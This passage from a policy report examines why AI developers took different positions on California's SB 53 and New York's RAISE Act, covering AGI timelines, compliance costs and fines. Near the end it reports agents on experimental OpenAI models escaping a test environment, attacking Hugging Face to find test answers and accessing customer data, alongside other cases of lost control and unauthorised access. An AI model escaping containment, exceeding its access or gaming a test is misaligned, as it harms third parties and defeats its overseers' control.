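The associations may have spoken for their large members, which help fund them, and an association can attack a popular safety bill without embarrassing any one company. Meta had particular reason to welcome the AI Alliance's letter because it had published the weights of its Llama models and had founded the Alliance with IBM. But Meta itself is not known to have made the open-model argument against either bill.

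An association's letter is not reliable evidence of what each member thought, partly because a company may stay in an association for its work on tax or copyright. CCIA wanted Newsom to veto SB 53, but Meta, one of its members, called the law a positive step after he signed it. The public record is consistent with Meta having disagreed with CCIA, changed its mind, or been content to let CCIA oppose the bill while Meta stayed on good terms with the governor.

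The AI Alliance shows even more clearly how hard it is to infer members' positions from a group's position. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reported that the group, which was behind an advertising campaign against the RAISE Act, had universities among its members. Few people would conclude that every one of those universities had studied the bill and decided to oppose it, and the same caution should apply to Google or Amazon.

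### Tech:NYC accepts the amended act

A week after the legislature passed the RAISE Act, Tech:NYC (2025) said the bill would place heavy compliance burdens on businesses, especially start-ups, and squander New York's lead in AI. The statement did not mention differences between states. When Hochul signed the act in December on the promise of amendments, Tech:NYC praised the act's alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

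The change suggests that much of the industry's objection was to having different rules in different states. Companies with $500 million in revenue already had to prepare for SB 53, so a near copy in New York would add little to their work. In June, New York had no Californian law to match, which may explain why Tech:NYC did not raise the point then. But the amendments also reduced the burdens the industry had complained about, by removing the release ban and cutting the fines by 90%. It is therefore unclear from the group's approval whether matching California's law or reducing those burdens mattered more.

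CCIA was still dissatisfied with the RAISE Act after legislators introduced replacement text based on SB 53. In a letter nine days later, in January 2026, it asked the legislature to improve the act before considering any more AI laws, but did not mention the replacement text.

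## Do expectations of fast AI progress explain the split?

Anthropic backed a state law because it thought AI would advance faster than Congress would act, while the Chamber of Progress told Governor Hochul that nobody had shown a need for urgency. Timelines, meaning estimates of how soon AI will reach a given level of ability, are therefore an obvious possible explanation for the split. A company that expects very powerful AI within a few years should want rules sooner than one that expects it in twenty, even if they come from a single state, because a federal law may come too late.

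Most executives' forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental task as well as a person, or superintelligence, which would do such tasks far better. If expectations of fast progress explained the split, executives' statements in 2025 would suggest strong support for SB 53 from Anthropic and xAI, somewhat weaker support from OpenAI and Meta, and the least interest from Google, but only Anthropic endorsed the bill.

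### What the executives forecast

Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this as AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields, uses a computer as a remote worker would, works alone on tasks for days or weeks, and can operate laboratory equipment and robots. That June, Clark (2025) gave the same dates in *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, his testimony to a House committee, but said only that such AI "could be buildable" by then.

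TIME reported in January 2025 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AGI would "probably get developed" during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. Altman also called AGI "a very sloppy term". In October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced AI research by March 2028, according to The Information. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (December 2025), Altman wrote that the company was "almost certain to build superintelligence" within another decade.

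In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" but gave no date for it. He wrote that its path would probably be decided during the rest of the decade. He expected "novel safety concerns" and said Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

Elon Musk, who founded xAI, gave the shortest forecast. He posted on 17 September 2025 that xAI had a chance of reaching AGI with its next model, Grok 5. In *Elon Musk thinks Grok 5 might actually reach AGI* (2025), TechRadar expected the model to be released by the end of that year. By December, Musk was predicting AGI perhaps as soon as 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025).

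Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave the longest timeline for AGI. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), an interview from spring 2025, he said AGI was "maybe" five to ten years away, though a shorter wait would not surprise him. He called Altman's and Amodei's timelines "ultra-short". Fortune (2025) reported the same five-to-ten-year range in June.

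| Company and leader | Public forecast in 2025 | Support for SB 53 that the hypothesis predicts | Actual position on SB 53 | Position on the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Dario Amodei | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Strong | Endorsed it before the final vote | Criticised the June bill; welcomed the amended act |
| xAI, Elon Musk | A chance of AGI with Grok 5; perhaps 2026 | Strong | No known statement | No known statement |
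| OpenAI, Sam Altman | AGI probably by January 2029 | Moderate | Asked California to accept federal or EU commitments instead; welcomed the signed law | Pressed for California's wording; welcomed the amended act |
| Meta, Mark Zuckerberg | Superintelligence "in sight"; no date | Moderate | No registered position; "a positive step" after signing | Lobbied; side unknown |
| Google, Demis Hassabis | AGI in perhaps 2030 to 2035 | Weak | No registered position; no known statement | Alphabet lobbied; side unknown |

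Anthropic fits the prediction and Google is at least consistent with it, but OpenAI, Meta and xAI don't fit well. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations*, a comparison of developers' positions published in November 2025, lists all three as having no public stance on SB 53. A company may stay silent about a bill it likes, so their silence isn't evidence that they disliked it. But a company that feared it had only two or three years to get rules in place would have had good reason to speak up.

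### Similar timelines, different positions

xAI is the clearest problem for the hypothesis. Musk posted his forecast about Grok 5 four days after the California legislature passed SB 53 and twelve days before Newsom signed it. If short timelines lead companies to support state laws, that was the moment for xAI to say something.

Musk publicly backed SB 1047 in August 2024 (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*), three months after predicting AGI for 2025. In 2025 his forecast was again about a year away, but he made no known public comment on SB 53, so something other than his timeline must explain the difference. He may have thought SB 53 too weak to bother with, since it dropped most of SB 1047's requirements, but he is not known to have said so.

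OpenAI's case is less clear. Altman's forecast was about two years longer than Anthropic's, which could justify a little more patience but hardly justify relying on Congress. In OpenAI's defence, its August 2025 letter did not ask California to wait. It proposed relying on the EU Code of Practice and federal testing agreements, which already existed, so a company in a hurry could have preferred them to a new state law. This defence is less convincing because the federal half of the proposal was weak.

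These forecasts may not reflect what the executives believed, because predicting that AGI is close helps a company raise money and recruit staff. Gizmodo made this point about Musk, noting that he signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development while secretly starting his own AI project. Hassabis told Perrigo that people had watered down the definition of AGI for various reasons, including fundraising. Anthropic has the same incentive, although its written definition makes its forecast easier to check than the others.

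Differing definitions of AGI also make the gap between Google and the rest look larger than it is. For Hassabis, AGI must have all the cognitive abilities of a human, and his test is whether an AI could have come up with general relativity from what Einstein knew, which is much harder than doing most paid work. When Perrigo asked about an automated researcher that could contribute meaningfully to AI research, Hassabis thought it was "a few years away". OpenAI's target of March 2028 was about three years away at the time. The two companies may therefore have had similar expectations about the technology and used "AGI" for different things. If so, Google's silence doesn't much support the hypothesis either.

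### How timelines entered the arguments

Amodei made the fullest public argument based on AI timelines in a *New York Times* essay on 5 June 2025, when the Senate was considering a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, which it later rejected. He wrote that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* reprinted this passage. Amodei argued that without a federal plan, a freeze would leave the country with no state or national rules.

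The Hill quoted him calling the motives for the freeze "understandable", since inconsistent state laws might be burdensome or weaken the US against China. Instead of a freeze, he proposed a federal rule requiring developers of the most capable models to publish how they test models, reduce risks and decide on a release. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he thought states could pass narrow disclosure rules in the meantime, to be replaced once Congress set a national standard. The version of SB 53 that Newsom signed was close to that description.

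A freeze starting in mid-2025 would have ended in mid-2035. If Amodei's two-year forecast was right, the world would have changed with eight years of the freeze left. The argument works nearly as well with the other executives' dates. Altman's forecast leaves more than six years, and even the late end of Hassabis's range falls just before the freeze would have ended. Anyone who accepted any of the forecasts in the table had reason to think ten years was too long. Yet OpenAI asked for federal preemption of state laws in 2025, and so did Meta, according to the Future of Life Institute. Preemption need not mean a ten-year freeze with nothing in its place, but long timelines don't easily explain their requests.

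Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* treated the essay as an established company's attempt to hold back rivals. Even if that were Amodei's motive, the dates would still be a good objection to a ten-year freeze. They are a weaker argument for any particular state law, because the law itself also has to be worth having.

In his August letter to Newsom, Lehane argued from competition with China but did not mention a timeline. Altman's forecast could have made the letter more forceful, because a few months' delay matters more if the race will be over in three or four years. But critics could then have replied that three or four years leaves little time to wait for Congress. It is unclear whether Lehane left the forecast out for that reason.

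Opponents of the RAISE Act went further and treated the lack of urgency as an argument in itself. CCIA and NetChoice, which both have Meta and Google as members, signed the joint letter of 12 May 2025 that called the bill premature. Eleven weeks later, Zuckerberg announced that superintelligence was in sight. This shows that a company whose leader expected superintelligence was willing to belong to groups that told legislators there was no rush, though it doesn't show that Meta contradicted itself.

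### Why a short timeline can also count against regulation

If AI progresses quickly, waiting for a law is riskier, but so is slowing down. Suppose Congress needs three years to pass a safety law, and a state law would delay American developers by three months in total while a Chinese competitor kept going. The faster AI progresses, the more both the three-year wait and the three-month delay would matter.

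| | Powerful AI is 2 years away | Powerful AI is 15 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for Congress | The law arrives a year too late | The law arrives 12 years early |
| Three months' delay from a state law | Costs one-eighth of the remaining time | Costs one-sixtieth of the remaining time |

In this made-up example, the person who expects powerful AI in two years has stronger reasons both to want the state law and to fear it. Two executives who expect powerful AI on the same date could still disagree about the law, because they could differ on how likely a catastrophe is without it, how much the law would reduce that risk, and how bad it would be for China to develop powerful AI first.

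Anthropic concluded from its forecast of fast AI progress that American companies should build quickly and under closer scrutiny. In its March submission, it asked the government to test models for national security risks, tighten controls on chip exports, and add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027. Clark's two main points in his June testimony were that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI and that winning would not be enough unless the country also got safety right.

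Fear of delay was a reasonable ground for opposing the June version of the RAISE Act, which would have let the state stop a release. It is a much weaker reason to oppose SB 53, which would delay a leading company very little. So an executive who expected fast AI progress and strongly feared China could still have supported SB 53, unless he thought it would lead to stricter laws.

Hassabis has a longer timeline but still takes the risks seriously. He told Perrigo that researchers should deal with the dangers of AGI before it arrives, because waiting until afterwards could be extremely risky. But he wanted international standards, because AI systems can spread worldwide wherever they are built. Someone with this view might consider a Californian law too local to matter much, however soon they expect AGI.

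### Disclosure as a compromise between timelines

A disclosure law can appeal to people who disagree by a decade or more about when powerful AI will arrive. Someone who expects it in 2027 wants outsiders to see developers' tests and safeguards immediately, and legislators can pass a disclosure law without first agreeing on what counts as safe. The law can also appeal to someone who expects powerful AI in 2040 and worries more that legislators will write the wrong rules too early, because it lets developers choose the tests. What developers publish may also help legislators write better rules later.

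In his June 2026 essay, which Anthropic released with a proposed federal law, Amodei said this second worry had shaped the company's choice. The exact form of the risks was unclear in 2023 and 2024, so a detailed law might have produced "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" and missed the main dangers. He said Anthropic had repeatedly run into this problem with its own voluntary policy. If a company fixes its safety requirements in advance, he wrote, items that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of the work. A company can then revise its own policy, but changing a law is much harder.

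The approach also appealed to people who were wary of early regulation. In January 2026 an essay in Lawfare praised Amodei's preference for rules based on evidence as a safeguard against "premature action". CSIS found that the modest state bills became law while the strictest ones stalled. This could be because people who disagree about how fast AI will progress can still agree on disclosure, or simply because companies put less effort into opposing laws that are cheap to comply with.

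The compromise requires time to gather evidence, and on Anthropic's forecast there was very little. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so legislators would have had about a year of published frameworks and model reports to learn from. They would have received the first official summary of incidents at about the time they needed a stronger law to be in force.

Anthropic's timeline alone seems to warrant something stronger than SB 53. Amodei more or less conceded this in 2026, writing that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough" but had "felt like all that was possible". Evidently, both Anthropic's forecast and its view of what legislators would accept shaped its position in 2025.

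### Positions changed in 2026, but did the forecasts?

By June 2026 Amodei thought that relying on transparency was no longer enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", modeled on the rules for cars, aircraft and drugs. He wanted qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models, and the government to be able to block those that posed unacceptable risks.

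Anthropic's expected date for powerful AI slipped by at least a few months while its demands grew, even though it asked for stricter rules because of faster progress, which seems to support the hypothesis. In March 2025 it expected powerful AI in a little under two years. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if current trends continued for "a year or two longer", which puts it between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

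The evidence of danger had changed. Amodei pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities he said could threaten banks and critical infrastructure, and he expected biological risks to follow soon. In 2025 he mostly had to argue from what AI might do later. Anthropic's position therefore seems to have followed what its models could already do and what policymakers were newly willing to consider more closely than its forecast of AI progress.

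Although Anthropic expected fast AI progress, it was not willing to accept every kind of state rule. WIRED (2026) reported that the company thought only the federal government should be able to block a release, although Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state government relations, described this as an evolving conversation.

OpenAI changed course in a similar way. In September 2026 it announced that it had built its research intern on schedule. This is a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI still expected an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reported that, at about the same time, Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety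 rules.

Days later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced OpenAI's support for four more California bills. He said the company had previously declined to endorse some of them but had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". He also wrote that states should legislate until Congress acted, which is close to what Anthropic had said when it endorsed SB 53 a year earlier.

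This is the most direct statement by any of these companies that AI progress changed its position on a state bill. But OpenAI had predicted the research intern eleven months earlier and met the goal on time, so if it had planned its policy around that prediction, it should have had little to reconsider. The prediction may have been more of a target than an expectation, as Altman had called the goal only "plausible". Or the jump may have come in other abilities, such as hacking. OpenAI may also have had political reasons for changing its position, since public pressure for regulation was growing.

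In the same post, Lehane listed SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI "has supported". OpenAI supported them only after the governors signed them, so the post is not reliable evidence of what the company wanted before then.

### How much do timelines explain?

Expectations of fast AI progress probably explain a modest part of the split. They help explain why Anthropic accepted a state law when it preferred a federal one, and they were the main reason it gave. But xAI, OpenAI and Meta didn't endorse SB 53 too, even though their leaders talked publicly as if AI would transform the world within the decade. Five companies and a single endorsement also provide very little evidence, and Anthropic differed from the others in more than its forecast, including how prominently it warned about catastrophe and how closely SB 53 matched its existing practice.

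Internal forecasts from the summer of 2025 would be the most useful evidence for testing this hypothesis. If planning documents at OpenAI, Meta and xAI contained much later dates than their leaders gave in public, the hypothesis would be much more plausible, because those companies would have been acting on what they actually expected. If the internal dates matched the public ones, the hypothesis would be nearly refuted. Records of what each company's lobbyists told the two governors would also help, by showing whether anyone privately used a timeline to argue for or against the bills.

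The next best evidence would be a company whose position changed after its forecast did. Google could become such a case. In May 2026, Hassabis said in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner, at or before the early end of the range he gave in 2025. If Google went on to support state safety laws and cited that forecast, there would be a stronger case that timelines explain the split. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the forecast from that of the new evidence of danger, which reached every company at about the same time.

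## How much do the laws cost, and who pays?

The second possible explanation for the split is compliance cost. A company should be more likely to support a law that costs it little, and to oppose one that costs it more than it costs competitors. For a leading developer that already published safety documents, the paperwork for SB 53 and the RAISE Act probably costs about $3 million a year. That is too little to explain why Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while OpenAI asked for a way around it. Delays to releases could cost far more, but the final laws rarely cause them.

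### Four kinds of cost

A safety law can cost a developer money by requiring it to write documents and run the tests they describe, by exposing it to fines and lawsuits, and sometimes by making it hold back a product.

| Cost | What the two laws add for large developers | What the leading companies already bore |
|---|---|---|
| Writing documents | A safety framework, a report on each new model, summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports; in New York, registration | Frameworks and system cards |
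| Running tests | No particular tests, but a company must do what its own framework promises | Most of the cost, under voluntary commitments |
| Legal exposure | Fines per violation; in California, lawsuits by employees who suffer retaliation | Lawsuits over misleading statements, under older laws |
| Delay | None, unless the report is late or the company's own framework calls for more safeguards first | Delays under their own policies |

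Writing the required documents costs the leading companies little because they had already done most of the work. Senator Wiener's office said SB 53 codified voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The law mainly adds incident reports, an anonymous channel for employees and summaries of risks from internal use. The summaries can be short, since both laws leave developers "significant discretion" over their content, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026).

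Testing costs much more than writing documents, but it is harder to tell how much of the testing is due to the laws. SB 53 adds nothing to a company's testing costs if the company would have run the same tests anyway. But if it would otherwise have scrapped a $20 million testing programme, the law costs it $20 million, and the law's main benefit is that those tests continue. A law that costs companies almost nothing is therefore probably not changing much either.

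SB 53 holds each company to the promises in its own framework, so a company can also keep this cost down by promising less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that frameworks differ in how often developers run evaluations and in what they commit to do about a dangerous model.

### What the published estimates cover

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what SB 53 or the RAISE Act costs a developer. California's fiscal analyses cover a bill's cost to public agencies, not to developers. SB 53 gave those agencies several new jobs, including setting up a system to receive incident reports and producing annual reports from three offices. California's taxpayers pay for this work, while New York charges large developers for their share of its regulator's costs.

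More cost estimates exist for the EU's AI Act, but they don't apply well to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one study that put compliance at up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system, and another that put it as high as €400,000 for some types of system. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might avoid the Act's requirements, repeats both figures. Neither paper made its own estimate. The first argues for automating compliance, so high manual costs support its argument.

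The 17% figure dates from 2021. According to CSIS, the EU was still reworking its draft to cover generative models in 2023, so the estimate can't have included the duties that now apply to frontier developers. For a large model that cost €100 million to build, 17% is €17 million, more than forty times the other estimate.

### A rough estimate for the two laws

The estimate below assumes that a year's work by a lawyer, researcher or manager costs $1 million, which is deliberately high, and that the company releases six frontier models a year. The staff-years are guesses and cover only the documents and reporting systems, not the tests or New York's fees.

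| Task in the first year | Staff-years if the company already publishes a framework and system cards | Staff-years if it starts from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or reviewing the framework | 0.5 | 3 |
| Reports on six models | 0.6 | 3 |
| Four summaries of risks from internal use | 1 | 2 |
| Incident reporting, employee channel, New York registration | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **3.1 ($3.1 million)** | **10 ($10 million)** |

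For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3.1 million is about 0.016%. Even if the real costs are double all the guesses, the share is only 0.03%. The share is highest for a company that has just passed the $500 million threshold and has never published anything, which would pay about 2% of its revenue in the first year.

California could raise these numbers by requiring more detail in companies' frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, lists the required level of detail among the choices the state still faces. Two people who worked on the guide have since joined companies the law covers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic and Dean Ball at OpenAI.

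Delaying a model's release would cost far more than preparing the documents. Suppose a new model would raise the $20 billion company's revenue by 5%. The company takes in about $385 million a week, so each week of delay would cost it about $19 million in sales, or six times the annual cost of the documents. Neither law lets the state order such a delay, though the June version of the RAISE Act did through its release ban.

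OpenAI has described costs of this kind, though SB 53 did not cause them. In August 2026 it said that stronger security for testing and training its models had taken "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It had also paused some internal work on a model called Astra. OpenAI gave no figures, but its statement suggests that the safeguards and delays are the main expense.

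### What the fines amount to

The table compares the maximum fines with the annual revenue of three companies: one exactly at the threshold, the hypothetical $20 billion developer, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had about $350 billion in revenue in 2024 and has grown since.

| Maximum fine | $500 million company | $20 billion company | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53; first violation in New York) | 0.2% | 0.005% | 0.0003% |
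| $3 million (repeat violation in New York) | 0.6% | 0.015% | 0.0009% |
| $10 million (June RAISE bill, first violation) | 2% | 0.05% | 0.003% |
| $30 million (June RAISE bill, repeat violation) | 6% | 0.15% | 0.009% |

Alphabet takes in $1 million roughly every minute and a half. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes, and $30 million in about 13 hours. Even the fines in the RAISE Act before Hochul reduced them would have been small for the largest developers. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million for the $20 billion company.

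If that company could release a model a week early by skipping a test it had promised to run, it would gain $19 million under the assumptions above and risk a $1 million fine, so the fine alone would not deter it.

A company's total penalty could exceed $1 million, because the limit applies to each violation. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that what counts as one violation is still legally unclear. If a company skips the same promised test on six models, a court might find one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or six, with a maximum of $6 million.

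### How the frameworks changed after January 2026

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The other leading developers already had voluntary frameworks in some form by then. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), which studies every public version of twelve developers' frameworks, provides the most detailed evidence on what happened to those documents.

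Zhu traced each commitment from one version of a framework to the next and recorded whether the company had weakened, strengthened or removed it. He then checked whether the company had disclosed the change in its own account of the revision. Language models did much of the classifying, and only Zhu checked it by hand, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

| Revision published in 2026 | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Changes the company's account did not clearly identify |
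|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, version 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| xAI, June | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

OpenAI is missing from the table because Zhu found no new numbered version of its framework from 2026.

SB 53 did not stop companies from loosening their commitments. Anthropic, the law's main supporter in the industry, weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments in one revision of its voluntary policy, which is separate from the framework it wrote for California. Meta added far more commitments than it loosened. It may have had the most catching up to do, in which case SB 53 required more writing from Meta than from its competitors.

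The companies also did not become more open about their changes. Companies published accounts of what they had changed for only eight revisions. In those made before 1 January 2026, 60% of the changes could not be clearly identified from the company's account, compared with 67% afterwards. With so few revisions, this doesn't show that the law made things worse, but it gives no sign of an improvement either.

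SB 53 requires companies to publish a justification for material changes, and Zhu found no explanation from xAI for any of the 44 changes. This looks like a violation if the June document is xAI's framework for SB 53, but xAI may have a separate document for California, as Anthropic does. Zhu does not accuse xAI of violating the law.

Anthropic's compliance framework is also hard to check. Its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has taken the first three off its website, so readers can't compare the texts to verify the changes the company describes.

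### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating triggered another promise in the framework, to have safeguards against the model going rogue, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

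OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability, though it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxy tests. OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode didn't find the wording ambiguous at all.

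The ambiguity may help OpenAI less than it seems. SB 53's good-faith defence covers misleading statements, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes no such defence for failing to follow a framework. A court would still have to decide what the framework required, and OpenAI's reading could be right.

The dispute also shows how SB 53 could delay a release after all. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI should have built more safeguards before the launch or changed its framework. Changing the framework would have taken much less work, since the law requires only the new text and a justification. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" for this reason.

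California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there is no public sign that he has fined OpenAI over the release.

### The Hugging Face attack and the state's lawsuit

A much more serious incident in July 2026 cost OpenAI nothing under SB 53's reporting rules. AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. They were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and accessed five customer datasets.

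*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) says that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack because the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Nobody died or was injured. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

That exclusion may be narrower than KQED suggests. It covers tests designed to provoke a model into deceiving its developer, but OpenAI was testing hacking skills. The state would still have had to show that the agents used deception to defeat OpenAI's controls and that the incident demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

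Mission Local reported that SB 53 also did not cover several other incidents in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The reporting duty costs companies little partly because it covers so few incidents.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, seven weeks after subpoenaing it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these cases, Xinhua reported.

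In the suit, Bonta asks for $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted each customer OpenAI had misled as a violation, 400,000 customers would bring the total to $2 billion. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and he is asking for court orders that could change how the company tests its models.

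OpenAI's largest legal exposure therefore seems to come from laws much older than SB 53. But SB 53 may add to that exposure indirectly, because it requires companies to publish more safety promises, and a broken promise is useful evidence in a case about misleading the public.

The lawsuit also raises the question of who pays when a developer spends too little on safety. Hugging Face had to investigate an attack it did nothing to cause. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the press release from California Attorney General Bonta's office announcing the suit, said the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

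### Small companies and large incumbents

OpenAI and Anthropic both warned in 2025 that state rules could hurt small companies. OpenAI wrote in its August letter to Newsom, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." This is true of fixed costs in general. In the estimate above, complying from scratch costs $10 million for both a company earning $510 million and one earning $20 billion, or 2% of the smaller company's revenue and 0.05% of the larger one's.

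But a company earning $510 million is well past the early stage, and the laws require very little of companies below the revenue threshold. Most start-ups never train a frontier model, so they have no duties under the laws. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) reported that even among large companies, only a small number of models had passed the computing threshold that year.

A start-up that does train a frontier model must publish the short transparency report. If the report takes one person five weeks, it costs about $100,000 at the rate assumed above, or 0.1% of the cost of training a $100 million model. The cost of computing keeps far more start-ups out of the market than SB 53 does.

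The same numbers are evidence against the claim that these laws protect large incumbents. A rule protects incumbents if newcomers must pay for compliance before they have customers, but SB 53's heavy duties begin only after a company's annual revenue passes $500 million. A newcomer can compete with OpenAI for years without writing a safety framework. The incumbents' advantage is over the very few rivals that have just passed that threshold and have to catch up.

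The argument is stronger against stricter rules. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require stronger cybersecurity and the monitoring of models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies, because competitors would need more safety staff and monitoring technology. He also thought the protections might be necessary. His warning is more credible because his company might well gain customers from such rules.

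Kimura's worry depends on the rules eventually reaching more companies. Smaller developers would avoid the new costs too if California kept the $500 million threshold. If the state lowered it because small developers can also build dangerous models, it would have to accept that the costs would give large companies some protection from competition.

### Does cost predict the positions?

Compliance cost is a poor predictor of which company endorsed SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it, and its existing practice was already close to what the bill required. But OpenAI and Google had also long published frameworks and system cards, so the bill was cheap for them too. OpenAI asked for a way around it, and Google said nothing. Meta probably had more to add to its framework than the others, yet it called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it. A few million dollars a year is a minor expense for all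 of these companies.

Cost better explains how hard the companies resisted each bill. OpenAI publicly criticised SB 1047, which could have stopped a release. It also lobbied against SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, but its public letter to Newsom asked for another way to comply, not for the bill's defeat. Anthropic was also warier of SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act than of SB 53. xAI fits the same pattern. In December 2025 it sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to reveal what data they train on. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets, and xAI is not known to have challenged it.

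Elon Musk is an exception. He backed SB 1047, the more expensive bill, and said nothing publicly about the cheaper one.

A company may also oppose a cheap law because it expects more expensive ones to follow. Andreessen Horowitz made this kind of objection when it complained that SB 53 set a precedent. Such a company's opposition depends little on the cost of SB 53 itself and mostly on how much stricter it expected the next laws to be.

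The companies' cost estimates from the summer of 2025 would settle most of this, particularly if they included the expected cost of later laws. Records of staff time before and after January 2026, and of any releases postponed to comply, would show whether those estimates were right. New York may provide the first firm figures in 2027, when large developers start paying for its new office, but those fees will be only a small part of the total cost.

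## Should a federal law replace the state laws?

The wish for one federal law, the third possible explanation for the split, cannot explain it alone, because supporters and opponents of SB 53 and the RAISE Act both say they would prefer a national standard. They disagree about what Congress would have to enact before the states gave up their own rules. By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted a national standard, and both state laws stood.

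### How Congress can displace a state law

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, even if their rules don't conflict with federal ones. A federal agency can override state rules only by using powers that Congress has given it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025), an opinion article in favour of preemption, warns that even Congress would find it hard to draft such a law, because "AI" has no settled definition and a loose one could void state rules on much older technology.

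Congress can set a minimum, which states may exceed, or a limit, which they may not. It can also freeze state laws without putting anything in their place. Suppose, for example, that Congress chose seven days as the usual deadline for reporting a serious AI incident:

| What Congress does | Deadline in California | Deadline in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Sets seven days as a minimum standard | 7 days | 72 hours |
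| Sets seven days as the only standard | 7 days | 7 days |
| Freezes state laws and sets no standard | None | None |

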